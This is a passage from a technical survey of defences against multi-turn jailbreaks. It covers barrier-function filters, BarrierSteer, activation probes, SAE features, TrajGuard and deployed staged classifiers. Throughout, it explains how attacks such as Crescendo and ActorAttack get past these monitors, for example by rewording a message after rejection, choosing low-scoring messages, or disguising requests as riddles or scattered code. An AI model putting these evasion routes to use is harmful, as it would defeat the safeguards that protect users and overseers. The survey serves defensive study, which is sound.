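| 6, second attempt | −0.0009 | 0.0001 |

With η = 0, the filter passes the first five messages and rejects the sixth by a margin of 0.0002, on a scale from −1 to 1. The attacker then asks for an example from a film instead. This message passes, and the reply gets a rating of 3.

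With η = 0.001, the filter would reject the second attempt too. Message 4 would pass by 0.0001, and message 3 is so close to the boundary that we can't tell from the rounded figure whether it would pass. Changing the threshold by 0.001 can therefore determine whether the filter allows an ordinary question about films. Scores may gather so close to zero because of how Hu and colleagues trained the predictor. One of the training penalties stops as soon as a score falls below zero, so it doesn't push the network to leave a wider margin.

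The fifth message shows the difference between the filter and the barrier function. Its score of −0.2174 appears comfortably safe, but the next message scored 0.0002. At η = 0, φ for the state after turn 5 must have been at least 0.0002, which puts that state outside the safe set. The filter did not detect this because it had not yet received the message that would exploit that state.

### What the theorem assumes

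According to the theorem in Hu and colleagues' paper, the model is invariantly safe if two conditions hold at every turn:

φ_k(x_{k−1}) < 0 and max φ_{k+1}(f(x_{k−1}, û)) < 0

The first condition requires that no plausible message would score above the threshold now. The second requires the same on the next turn, whichever plausible message comes now.

The proof assumes that if the safety predictor rates every plausible message as safe, the replies to those messages will be safe. But the predictor is a trained network that makes errors, and the theorem puts no limit on them.

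The proof also assumes that f accurately describes how the conversation develops. Hu and colleagues trained f on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and then used it with other models, which may answer the same question differently. They acknowledge that performance may degrade on models that differ a lot from those they tested.

Nobody can list every reasonable message a user might send, so Hu and colleagues instead assume that each attack message is already the worst possible choice for the current turn and the next. If so, checking the messages that attackers sent is enough. But an attack like Crescendo searches for wording that works on the model, and there is no reason to expect it to find the worst wording every time.

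Filtering makes the result almost circular, because once the filter has removed every message with h + η ≥ 0, the remaining messages score below the threshold by construction. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the predictor will keep rating the conversation as safe. It does not guarantee that the replies are harmless, give a maximum probability of a jailbreak, or cover attacks unlike the training data. If its assumptions held in practice, no attack in the study's tests would have succeeded, but some attacks succeeded against each model.

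### Results by attack and model

Hu and colleagues built their training data from 1,000 harmful requests, using four multi-turn attack methods against GPT-3.5-turbo. They tested the filter on 200 different requests from HarmBench, with at most eight turns per attack and GPT-4o as the judge. The test attacks were Crescendo, ActorAttack and Opposite-day, which asks for the opposite of the harmful goal and then reverses the request. All three were also used to build the training data.

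Each cell gives the ASR without the filter, then with η = 0, then with η = 0.001. A dash marks a setting with no published figure. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from a later experiment, which presumably used the stricter threshold.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.5% → 13.5% → 4.0% | 56.0% → 43.0% → 23.5% | 78.5% → 65.5% → 37.5% |
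| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 21.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 48.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 64.5% → 32.5% |
| o1 | 51.0% → 24.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 42.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 47.5% → 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → – → 4.0% | 21.5% → – → 12.0% | 9.5% → – → 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5% → 12.0% → 4.0% | 45.0% → 36.0% → 18.0% | 40.5% → 31.0% → 15.0% |
| Phi-4 | 40.5% → 8.0% → 1.5% | 38.0% → 28.5% → 15.5% | 33.0% → 27.5% → 12.0% |
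| GPT-5 | 35.5% → – → 4.0% | 35.0% → – → 15.0% | 32.5% → – → 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → – → 11.0% | 37.0% → – → 30.0% | 25.0% → – → 13.5% |

With the stricter threshold, the filter stopped at least about four-fifths of the otherwise successful ActorAttack conversations on every model. It stopped a smaller share of the Crescendo ones, from about a fifth on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to three-fifths on Llama-3-8B. With η = 0, it hardly affected Crescendo on o1. On Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning the model to refuse the training attacks worked better than the filter with η = 0 against both ActorAttack (7.0%) and Crescendo (26.5%), but the fine-tuned model refused more harmless questions.

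The filter also gave some protection against unfamiliar attacks. When Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data, those attacks had ASRs of 17.5% and 15.0% on Llama-3-8B, well below those on the undefended model. They also tested the filter on conversations from Li and colleagues' human attackers, condensed into single prompts, and the ASR on GPT-4o fell from 76.7% to 20.1%. Those prompts were fixed in advance, so nobody could respond to a rejection as a human attacker would.

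The theorem guarantees little in practice, but training that accounts for the next turn seems to help. One training penalty applies when the predictor gives a high score to the next message early in a conversation, when the conversation is presumably still safe. Without this penalty, ActorAttack's success rate at η = 0 rose from 13.5% to 38.5% on GPT-3.5-turbo and from 12.0% to 24.5% on Llama-3-8B. It isn't clear why a penalty that lowers early scores helps catch more attacks, but it may make the network separate the early turns of an attack from the late ones more clearly.

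### The cost of a stricter threshold

Hu and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU and counted a question as answered wrongly if the filter rejected it. MT-Bench rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The results on Llama-3-8B were as follows.

| η | MMLU | MT-Bench | ActorAttack ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 66.00% | 7.96 | 42.5% |
| 0 | 63.76% | 7.90 | 12.0% |
| 0.0002 | 62.75% | 7.90 | 7.5% |
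| 0.0004 | 60.04% | 7.81 | 5.5% |
| 0.0006 | 55.83% | 7.56 | 4.0% |
| 0.0008 | 51.22% | 7.50 | 4.0% |
| 0.001 | 46.65% | 7.42 | 4.0% |

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) already reported the fall from 66.00% to 46.65% in the first version of the paper. The only discrepancy is at η = 0, where another table in the 2026 version gives 64.52%. Raising the threshold from 0.0006 to 0.001 lowered the MMLU score by nine points but stopped no additional ActorAttack conversations. Hu and colleagues recommend η = 0.0005, which would lower the score by 6 to 10 points, judging by the neighbouring settings.

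The MMLU scores also show how often the filter rejects ordinary questions. At η = 0.001, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 66.00 to 46.65, so the filter rejected about 29% of the questions that the model would have answered correctly. The same calculation gives 28% to 29% for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and Phi-4. The figures are similar because the filter takes only the question as input, so it rejects much the same questions for every model.

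An over-refusal test alone would have missed most of this damage. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate rose only from 7.8% to 9.6% at the same threshold. Hu and colleagues attribute the MMLU drop to general-knowledge questions that arrive without context and are unlike anything in the training data. If so, scores close to zero partly reflect unfamiliar text, and a stricter threshold rejects unfamiliar questions along with harmful ones. Refusal rates on XSTest also rose for the newer models, from 5.2% to 12.2% for GPT-5 and from 3.5% to 7.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

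### An adaptive attack that chose the wrong messages

Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the filter's scores. At each turn, the attacker generated three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest score. On GPT-3.5-turbo with η = 0, Crescendo's success rate rose from 43.0% to 43.5%, which is one more success in 200 attempts.

This is weak evidence of robustness, because a high score makes rejection more likely. The selection rule is based on the theorem's worst-case message, but an attacker trying to pass the filter would send the candidate with the lowest score. Finding a message that passes might not take long, because the filter's code is public, the embedding model is freely available, and in the bank-robbery example a second attempt passed at η = 0 without access to the scores.

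### Tests by other researchers

Song and colleagues tested the filter on their MultiBreak collection, with one attempt per attack. It reduced the ASR from 71.0% to 19.4% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 62.1% to 24.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. On the Llama model, X-Boundary, which retrains the model to separate harmful activations from harmless ones, did somewhat better, with an ASR of 18.1%. X-Boundary needs access to the weights, so they could not run it on GPT-4.1-mini.

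Both defences worked best on requests about weapons, fraud and computer intrusion, and left the most jailbreaks in risky professional advice (such as medical or financial advice), adult content and harmful speech. MultiBreak shows that the filter can stop many attacks that its developers did not write. However, the attackers' messages are scripted in advance, so the test doesn't include attackers who reword a message after the filter rejects it.

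The filter did much worse against attacks run live. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared it with their own defence, in which the model writes an assessment of the conversation before each reply. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 120 harmful requests, using three attacks. Chain-of-Attacks automatically breaks a goal into steps, ICON places the request within an authoritative-looking framework, and AMA searches iteratively for a successful attack.

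| Attack | No defence | Barrier-function filter | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

The filter was about as effective against ActorAttack as in Hu and colleagues' tests, and it also stopped most ICON attacks. It made little difference against X-Teaming, Chain-of-Attacks and Foot-In-The-Door. Miah and colleagues conclude that the barrier transfers to some styles of attack but not to others. If they used the filter as published, its unfamiliarity with the attacks can't be the whole explanation, because Crescendo was in its training data and still succeeded 60.0% of the time. A lenient threshold may also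 have contributed, since Crescendo's success rate fell by about a fifth, as it did in Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B with η = 0.

Miah and colleagues also estimated how much more effort an attacker needs for each successful jailbreak. The filter multiplied the effort by 31.3 for ICON and 6.5 for ActorAttack, but only by 1.5 for Crescendo and by 1.1 or 1.2 for the three attacks that it barely affected. The average ASR was lower with an ordinary safety reminder in the prompt, at 44.0%, than with the filter. However, averaged over two test sets, the reminder reduced the share of harmless but sensitive requests that were fully answered from 93.0% to 61.1%, while the filter reduced it only to 87.5%.

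The comparison favours TRACE in one respect, since its training data included five of the seven attacks. TRACE still did much better than the filter on the other two, Foot-In-The-Door and AMA.

### BarrierSteer: a barrier inside the model

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions to the protected model's own activations. Its method, BarrierSteer, checks the activation at layer 20 for each token of a reply and corrects it if necessary. The method aims to keep the model in a safe set during a single reply, whereas Hu and colleagues' filter follows the conversation from one message to the next.

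BarrierSteer learns one or more barriers b from activations on safe and unsafe replies. An activation h is safe if b(h) ≥ 0, which is the opposite of the filter's sign convention. Each barrier is a five-layer neural network, so its boundary can be curved. Training pushes safe activations to satisfy all the barriers and unsafe ones to violate at least one. Every token of an unsafe reply counts as unsafe, even if only part of the reply is harmful.

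When an activation h_t falls on the wrong side, the method looks at the step the model was taking from the previous token's activation, v = h_t − h_{t−1}. It replaces v with the closest step u that satisfies

∇b(h_t) · u + α b(h_t) ≥ 0

where ∇b is the direction in which the barrier rises fastest and α sets the strength. The corrected activation is h_{t−1} + u.

Suppose activations have two entries and the barrier b is 2 minus the first entry, so an activation is safe while its first entry is at most 2. The activation moves from (1, 0) to (3, 1), where b = −1. The original step is (2, 1), and with α = 0.01 the closest permitted step is (−0.01, 1). The corrected activation is therefore (0.99, 1), which is safe. The correction doesn't affect the second entry.

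If there are several barriers, BarrierSteer combines them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b_k(h))

With a large κ, B is close to the smallest of the individual values, so one violated barrier is enough to trigger a correction. The combined correction has an exact formula, and computing it takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on a small Qwen model. SaP, an earlier method that corrects activations with linear boundaries, took 140 to 191 milliseconds.

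Tran and colleagues prove that a correction keeps a safe activation in the safe set or moves an unsafe one towards it. The proof uses a simplified description of how activations change from one token to the next. They note that the guarantee applies to activations, not to the generated text, and depends on the barriers having learned the right property.

### Curved and straight boundaries

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 harmful requests with nine attacks from HarmBench. They had collected the training data with the same nine attacks but different requests. They also tested an adaptive attack, not used in training, that optimised its prompt against the defended model. Arrows run from the undefended model's result to the result with BarrierSteer.

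| Model | Average ASR, nine attacks | Same, with SaP | Adaptive attack | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 8.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 23.9% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 6.9% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 5.4% | 62.0% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

The near-zero rates in the first column of results apply only to familiar attacks. Against the adaptive attack, protection ranged from almost complete on Llama-2-7B to slight on Gemma-2-9B, where results also varied widely between training runs. A higher α stopped more adaptive attacks on Qwen2-1.5B, but at α = 0.1 the model refused 60.1% of the harmless XSTest questions.

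MMLU scores barely changed, except for a loss of 1.7 points on Ministral-8B. But on Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The drop was almost the same with three other steering methods, and it occurred even with BarrierSteer at a tenth of its normal strength. It may therefore come from something these tests had in common rather than from the barriers.

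SaP and BarrierSteer differ in both how they correct activations and the shape of their boundaries, so the table can't show how much the curved boundary contributes. In a second experiment that isolates this contribution, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, each on a different category of harm, and combined them. The share of harmful replies fell from 22.77% to 0.86%. When they replaced the neural networks with linear probes, changing nothing else, the share was 2.89%. The linear probes, which have straight boundaries, therefore gave most of the reduction, though the neural barriers left less than a third as many harmful replies.

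The size and direction of the correction mattered too. Tran and colleagues tested a variant that used the learned barrier only to determine when to apply an ordinary fixed steering vector. It reduced attacks much less than BarrierSteer did, even though both detected unsafe activations in the same way.

None of the attacks was a multi-turn conversation, and the models had no tools. Crescendo could get past BarrierSteer for the same reason it might get past CAST's gate: Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe classified the model's replies to it as harmless. A curved boundary may not prevent this, since that probe was also a small neural network. Training an additional barrier on replies from multi-turn attacks would be a fairly easy experiment, because BarrierSteer can combine it with the existing barriers without retraining them.

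## Detection experiments: linear probes against sparse-autoencoder features

A monitor that only reads activations avoids the side effects of refusal vectors, clamps and BarrierSteer, though it can still miss attacks and raise false alarms. Most of these monitors use a linear probe. A well-tuned linear probe on raw activations has usually done at least as well as sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features, which researchers had hoped would work better.

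### From token scores to a decision

For the activation h_t of token t, a linear probe's score is

s_t = σ(w · h_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the learned values are w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5, an activation h_t = (3, 1) gives a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82.

A reply of 200 tokens gives 200 scores, and the operator needs one decision. The monitor can compare their mean or their maximum with a threshold. It can also keep a running average, which it updates after each token:

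p_t = αs_t + (1 − α)p_{t−1}, starting from p_0 = 0

The table applies all three rules to two made-up replies of five tokens, with α = 0.5. The monitor raises a flag at 0.5.

| Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Highest running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The mean flags neither reply, and the maximum flags both. The running average flags only the first, where the two high scores are consecutive, although both replies contain nearly the same mix of high and low scores.

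An operator would choose a separate threshold for each rule, so the maximum isn't necessarily the strictest. The rules also behave differently as a conversation gets longer. If nine harmless replies average 0.1 and a harmful one of the same length averages 0.9, the mean over the whole conversation is only 0.18. The maximum avoids this dilution, but a long harmless conversation has more chances to produce a stray high score. A running average is less sensitive to stray scores, but earlier scores quickly lose weight. With α = 0.5, a score's weight halves with every later token, so scores from one turn barely affect the average in the next.

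Some evidence suggests that the order of the values carries information that an average throws away. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, converted the activations at several layers into predictions of the next token and measured how uncertain each prediction was. The average uncertainty over a prompt barely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. A measure of whether uncertainty tended to rise or fall along the prompt did better, especially in the intermediate layers. The measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of positions:

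τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs

For the values 4, 3, 1, 2, one pair rises and five fall, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. Harmful prompts had a downward trend in Llama and Qwen models but an upward one in Gemma, so a monitor would have to learn the direction for each model. Harmful and harmless prompts were also less separated when they were similar in style, which suggests that the trend partly reflects style. The tests used single prompts and no tools, and Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether the prompts led to harmful answers.

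### What an SAE-based moderator reads

An SAE-based moderator passes each activation through the SAE's encoder and classifies the resulting feature strengths. A common version takes the highest strength that each feature reaches anywhere in the text and gives these maxima to a linear probe:

S = σ(Σ w_i max_t f_{t,i} + b)

Here f_{t,i} is the strength of feature i at token t. Because the maximum is taken over tokens before classification, different features can peak in different places. If a feature for explosives peaks in the second turn and one for step-by-step instructions peaks in the seventh, the classifier receives both peaks together. This could help detect an attack that spreads its aim over several turns, but it could also flag a harmless conversation that touches on both subjects separately.

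An SAE may have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers usually select some before training the probe. They average each feature's activation over the harmful examples and over the harmless ones, then keep the features with the largest differences between the two averages.

Sparse-autoencoder features appeal to operators because a flag may come with an explanation. The moderator can list the features that contributed most to the score, which gives a reviewer more information than a score of 0.93 alone. But the explanation depends on how accurately the features are labelled. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified Italian subject matter with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

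SAE features might also make detection more accurate. If the SAE has already isolated a concept in a few features, a probe on those features should need fewer labelled examples to detect it. The probe should also be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so transfer better to unfamiliar text. However, encoding loses information, so a classifier that sees only the features lacks some of what is available to a linear probe on the full activation.

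### Head-to-head tests

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five other methods, including logistic regression (the standard linear probe) and small neural networks, on 113 classification tasks, mainly using activations from Gemma-2-9B. They trained every method and chose whichever did best on validation data, as an engineer might. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on separate test data.

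With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Linear probes may leave little room for improvement when examples are plentiful, but SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when there were as few as two training examples, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some examples had wrong labels.

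SAE probes fared even worse on eight tasks with altered test data, where logistic regression often beat them. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Removing features that looked irrelevant to the task helped a little in some cases, but most of the loss remained. An attacker might exploit the same narrowness by changing language or wording.

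These tests read only the last token of each text. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's maximum over all tokens instead, SAE probes seemed much better, beating the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The researchers then gave the raw-activation probe a way to use all the tokens too:

S = Σ a_t (v · h_t), where a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

This is a weighted average of token scores. Training determines v, which sets each token's score, and q, which sets its weight. Equal weights give a mean, while putting nearly all the weight on one token acts much like taking the maximum. Once this option was available, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of tasks. Much of their apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes that used every token with a baseline that used only the last.

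Sparse-autoencoder features did help Kantamneni and colleagues notice faults in the data. For instance, a punctuation feature led them to discover that the AI-written texts in a set of human and AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They found the same fault with an ordinary linear probe by looking at which tokens it scored highest. The study tested probing in general and did not cover multi-turn attacks or tools.

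Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, reported better results for SAEs. At OpenAI, they used a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for moderation, concentrating on harassment and violence. They also tested whether probes could recognise wrong answers to factual questions and positive film reviews. SAE probes that took each feature's maximum generally did better than a linear probe on the last token, except on film reviews when training examples were scarce. With the full training set, ten features were enough for competitive results on harassment. Taking the maximum of each raw activation entry did not help, probably because a single entry has no consistent meaning.

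Another method did about as well without an SAE. Tillman and Mossing added a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, then applied a linear probe to the last token of the prompt. This worked best when labelled examples were scarce. In four transfer tests it matched or beat the plain linear probe, while the SAE probe did worse than the plain one in two of them. However, the model has to process the passage again with the question attached, which in a chat means reprocessing a growing conversation at every turn.

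Some of the moderation passages were multi-turn conversations, but ordinary ones rather than jailbreaks, and the tests did not involve tools. Tillman and Mossing also measured transfer between single messages and conversations, though the paper is inconsistent about which they used for training. The methods performed more similarly in this test than in the transfer from English to other languages.

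The comparison closest to jailbreak detection comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who reported in 2025 on detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They wanted a probe that would still work on prompts unlike its training data. These prompts used new jailbreaks, according to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work. Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) probes did worse than linear probes, which the team found were very effective and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. The task was to classify prompts, not conversations or tool calls.

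These results do not show a reliable advantage for SAE features over a well-tuned linear probe. Tillman and Mossing found an advantage over a probe that reads one token, but they did not include the learned weighting that removed much of the SAE advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. A defender who doesn't already have an SAE would also need a lot of compute to train one. OpenAI's was trained on about 144 billion tokens. SAE features are probably better used to help a person investigate what a linear probe has flagged. The comparisons do not show whether taking each feature's maximum would help against a jailbreak whose evidence is spread over several turns.

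### TrajGuard: watching a reply as the model writes it

Many detectors classify the input before the model answers. For example, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, classify single prompts from activations at each layer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrajGuard* that this is often too early, because an attacker can disguise the aim of a prompt, but a harmful reply must eventually make that aim explicit to be useful.

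Their monitor starts from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. At each of eight layers, it reduces the activations to 64 numbers and records the average and spread of each group. While the model writes, the monitor measures how far the current activation is from each group and subtracts:

r_t = d(harmless) − d(harmful)

The distance d takes each group's spread into account. When the activation is a single number, d is its distance from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose harmless instructions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. An activation at 2 is two standard deviations from both averages, so r = 0. An activation at 4 is four standard deviations from the harmless average and one from the harmful average, so r = 3.

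The monitor smooths r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and averages the result over the eight layers. It then updates a running average, with a weight of 0.2 on the new value and 0.8 on the previous average. When the running average stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges whether the prompt and partial reply are safe. In the main tests, the judge was the protected model with separate instructions. If the judge finds the reply harmful, the system stops it. Otherwise, the system resets the running average to zero and the model continues.

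Liu and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts often scored in the harmless range just before the model answered, and that the scores rose as it wrote. On average, Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens to start drifting clearly towards the harmful region, while Vicuna-7B did so almost immediately. The monitor typically caught attacks after 18 to 33 tokens, but it needed about 86 to catch DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes.

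The tests used 100 HarmBench behaviours and 12 attacks, of which only ActorAttack was multi-turn. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the reply the highest harmfulness score. In these tests, Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, read only the prompts.

| Model | Average ASR: no defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard | ActorAttack ASR: no defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
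| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% | 68% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% | 79% | 21% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% | 82% | 21% | 14% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% | 85% | 21% | 7% |

TrajGuard did better than Qwen3Guard against ActorAttack on every model. But only TrajGuard could use the partial reply, so the comparison doesn't show that activations are better than text. A fairer baseline would have used it too.

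It is also hard to tell how much of the protection comes from the activations. On Vicuna-7B, the monitor without the judge wrongly stopped an additional 18.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.0% for the full system. The judge alone, checking the reply every 40 tokens, also wrongly stopped an additional 1.0%, but it added 750 milliseconds per reply, compared with 190 for the full system. The clearest benefit of the activation score in this experiment is therefore speed. Liu and colleagues did not report how many attacks each version stopped, so the judge alone might have been about as effective as the full system.

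The rule for combining scores had a large effect on both ASR and false positives. On Vicuna-7B, triggering the judge after a single high value gave an ASR of 2% and raised the false-positive rate by 8.9 percentage points. Waiting for three high values in a row gave an ASR of 5% and a 1.5-point increase, and waiting for five gave 10% and 0.8 points. The default is a reasonable compromise for these replies, which were usually limited to 128 tokens. The tests provide less evidence about long replies that become harmful only near the end.

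None of the tests involved tools or an attacker who knew about TrajGuard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access could look for prompts that keep the activations in the harmless region.

### Drift within a reply and drift across turns

TrajGuard follows activations from one token to the next within a reply. A multi-turn attack may also produce a change from one turn to the next, like the growing harmfulness signal that Husieva and Alvarez found in attackers' messages. Liu and colleagues did not measure changes between turns.

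A monitor can detect drift within a reply but miss drift across replies. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the highest running averages in four successive replies are 1, 2, 3 and 4. No reply triggers the judge, though the scores are rising steadily. Detecting this would require keeping a score from each turn and checking for an upward trend. The trend alone wouldn't prove an attack, because a chemistry student's questions may also become more technical and look more sensitive over time.

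The conversation can also weaken the signal within a reply, as it did in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment with Crescendo. TrajGuard might therefore detect little drift in the reply that matters most. Its results against ActorAttack suggest that this doesn't happen with every multi-turn attack, but Crescendo was not among the twelve attacks tested.

### Larger models and more labels

Training a probe to detect multi-turn attacks requires labelled conversations, which are slow and expensive to collect. Wu and Wei studied how much probes improve with more labels and larger models in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026). They trained probes on 20 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and one million labelled examples.

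Six new datasets were built for these experiments because many existing ones were too easy. Harmful and harmless examples used different vocabulary, so a classifier that only counted words could often predict the labels. The new examples come in pairs that share almost all their words. For example, one request asks which printer makes passable banknotes, and the harmless version asks which makes passable stage money. A probe can't separate these by recognising that the subject is printing. The datasets cover false statements, agreement with a user's false claims, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

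Wu and Wei compared a linear probe on the last token with CC++, a design that Anthropic developed for production use. CC++ reads all the layers, scores every token, smooths the scores and takes their maximum. They defined probe error as E = 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 0. With a million labels, the error fell with model size N, in billions of parameters, according to

E(N) = AN^(−α)

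For CC++ on false statements, using Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of model size multiplied the error (1 − AUROC) by about 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest. Even with the largest model's AUROC of 0.944, the probe could miss about half of the false statements if it had to keep false alarms rare.

With D labels instead of a million, the error is approximately

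E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B was 3,400 in the same test. For a model with 16 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.29 with 850 labels, 0.12 with 8,500 and 0.086 with 85,000. Further labels would help little, because the error can't fall below 0.081 without a larger model.

The same formulas fitted the other tasks and model families reasonably well, but with different constants. Doubling model size reduced the error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% in Ministral-3. Wu and Wei also fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the next model's error. These predictions were within 0.02 of the actual error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest of the smaller models.

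The simpler probe was often better when labels were scarce. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on false statements, CC++ overtook the last-token probe at about 9,100 labels, close to the predicted 9,300. The MultiBreak collection of multi-turn attacks is only slightly larger than that. If the pattern holds for conversations, a defender with a few thousand examples may do better with a last-token probe than with a more complex one.

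Wu and Wei did not test that, since their jailbreak data consists of single prompts, each a request placed in a public template or disguised by a simple encoding. They also did not compare either probe with SAE features, and they fitted the formulas mainly to base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants.

The agent data is also limited. The prompt-injection examples place requests inside 65 templates from three benchmarks for tool-using agents (AgentDojo, CyberSecEval and InjecAgent). The templates look like e-mails, web pages or tool results, but no agent acted on them. Each example is a fixed text that ends with a refusal, and its label depends on whether the hidden request is harmful. A planted instruction to do something harmless is therefore labelled harmless, even though a real agent should ignore it. A probe trained on these labels could recognise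 a request for malware in a tool result and still miss a planted instruction to forward an ordinary-looking file.

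## Reports from deployed systems

The CC++ probe that Wu and Wei tested comes from a system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind published a study of probes for its Gemini models in the same month. Developers can measure things that outside researchers can't, such as how often a monitor interrupts ordinary customers and what it costs to run on all traffic, but outsiders can't inspect the data or repeat the tests. Anthropic's study covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's covers only cyberattacks.

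### Reading a reply together with its prompt

Anthropic's previous system used two language models as classifiers, one reading the user's prompt and the other reading Claude's reply without the prompt. Some attackers evaded them by scattering a harmful request through a long harmless text, such as a computer program, and telling Claude to reassemble it. Others did so by making Claude answer in riddles or use innocent names for chemicals, so that the reply made sense only to someone who had also read the prompt.

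These disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues take the gap between the two attacks as a sign that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the conversation that led to it. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes. Reading the reply in context could also help against multi-turn jailbreaks. However, the exchange classifier was larger than the old reply classifier, and the new system took about 50% more compute to run than the old one.

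### Why rare attacks call for two stages

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless exchanges would flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless exchanges. If the service refused every flagged exchange, it would turn away about 111 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

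In a staged design, a flag from the first monitor leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first monitor can be allowed many more false alarms. Suppose it flags 98 of the 100 attacks and 5% of the harmless exchanges. A more accurate classifier that uses more compute then reads about 500,000 exchanges instead of 10 million. If it recognises 95% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless exchanges, the system stops 93 attacks and refuses about 500 harmless requests. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are those that look most like attacks.

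The two attacks that the first monitor missed never reach the second classifier. This could be a serious weakness against multi-turn jailbreaks. If the first monitor is a probe that classifies Crescendo replies as harmless, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe did, improving the second classifier won't correct the mistake.

Anthropic's first staged system screened all traffic with a small language model and sent about 10% of it to a second model that cost three times as much to run. The first stage cost 33% of what running the second model on all traffic would have cost, and the second stage cost 10%. Screening therefore accounted for about 77% of the total, so a cheaper first stage would save a lot of money.

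### Training a probe to judge an unfinished reply

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a linear probe that reads the raw activations from every layer of the protected model. They cite classifiers built on SAE features as related work, but their probe does not use those features.

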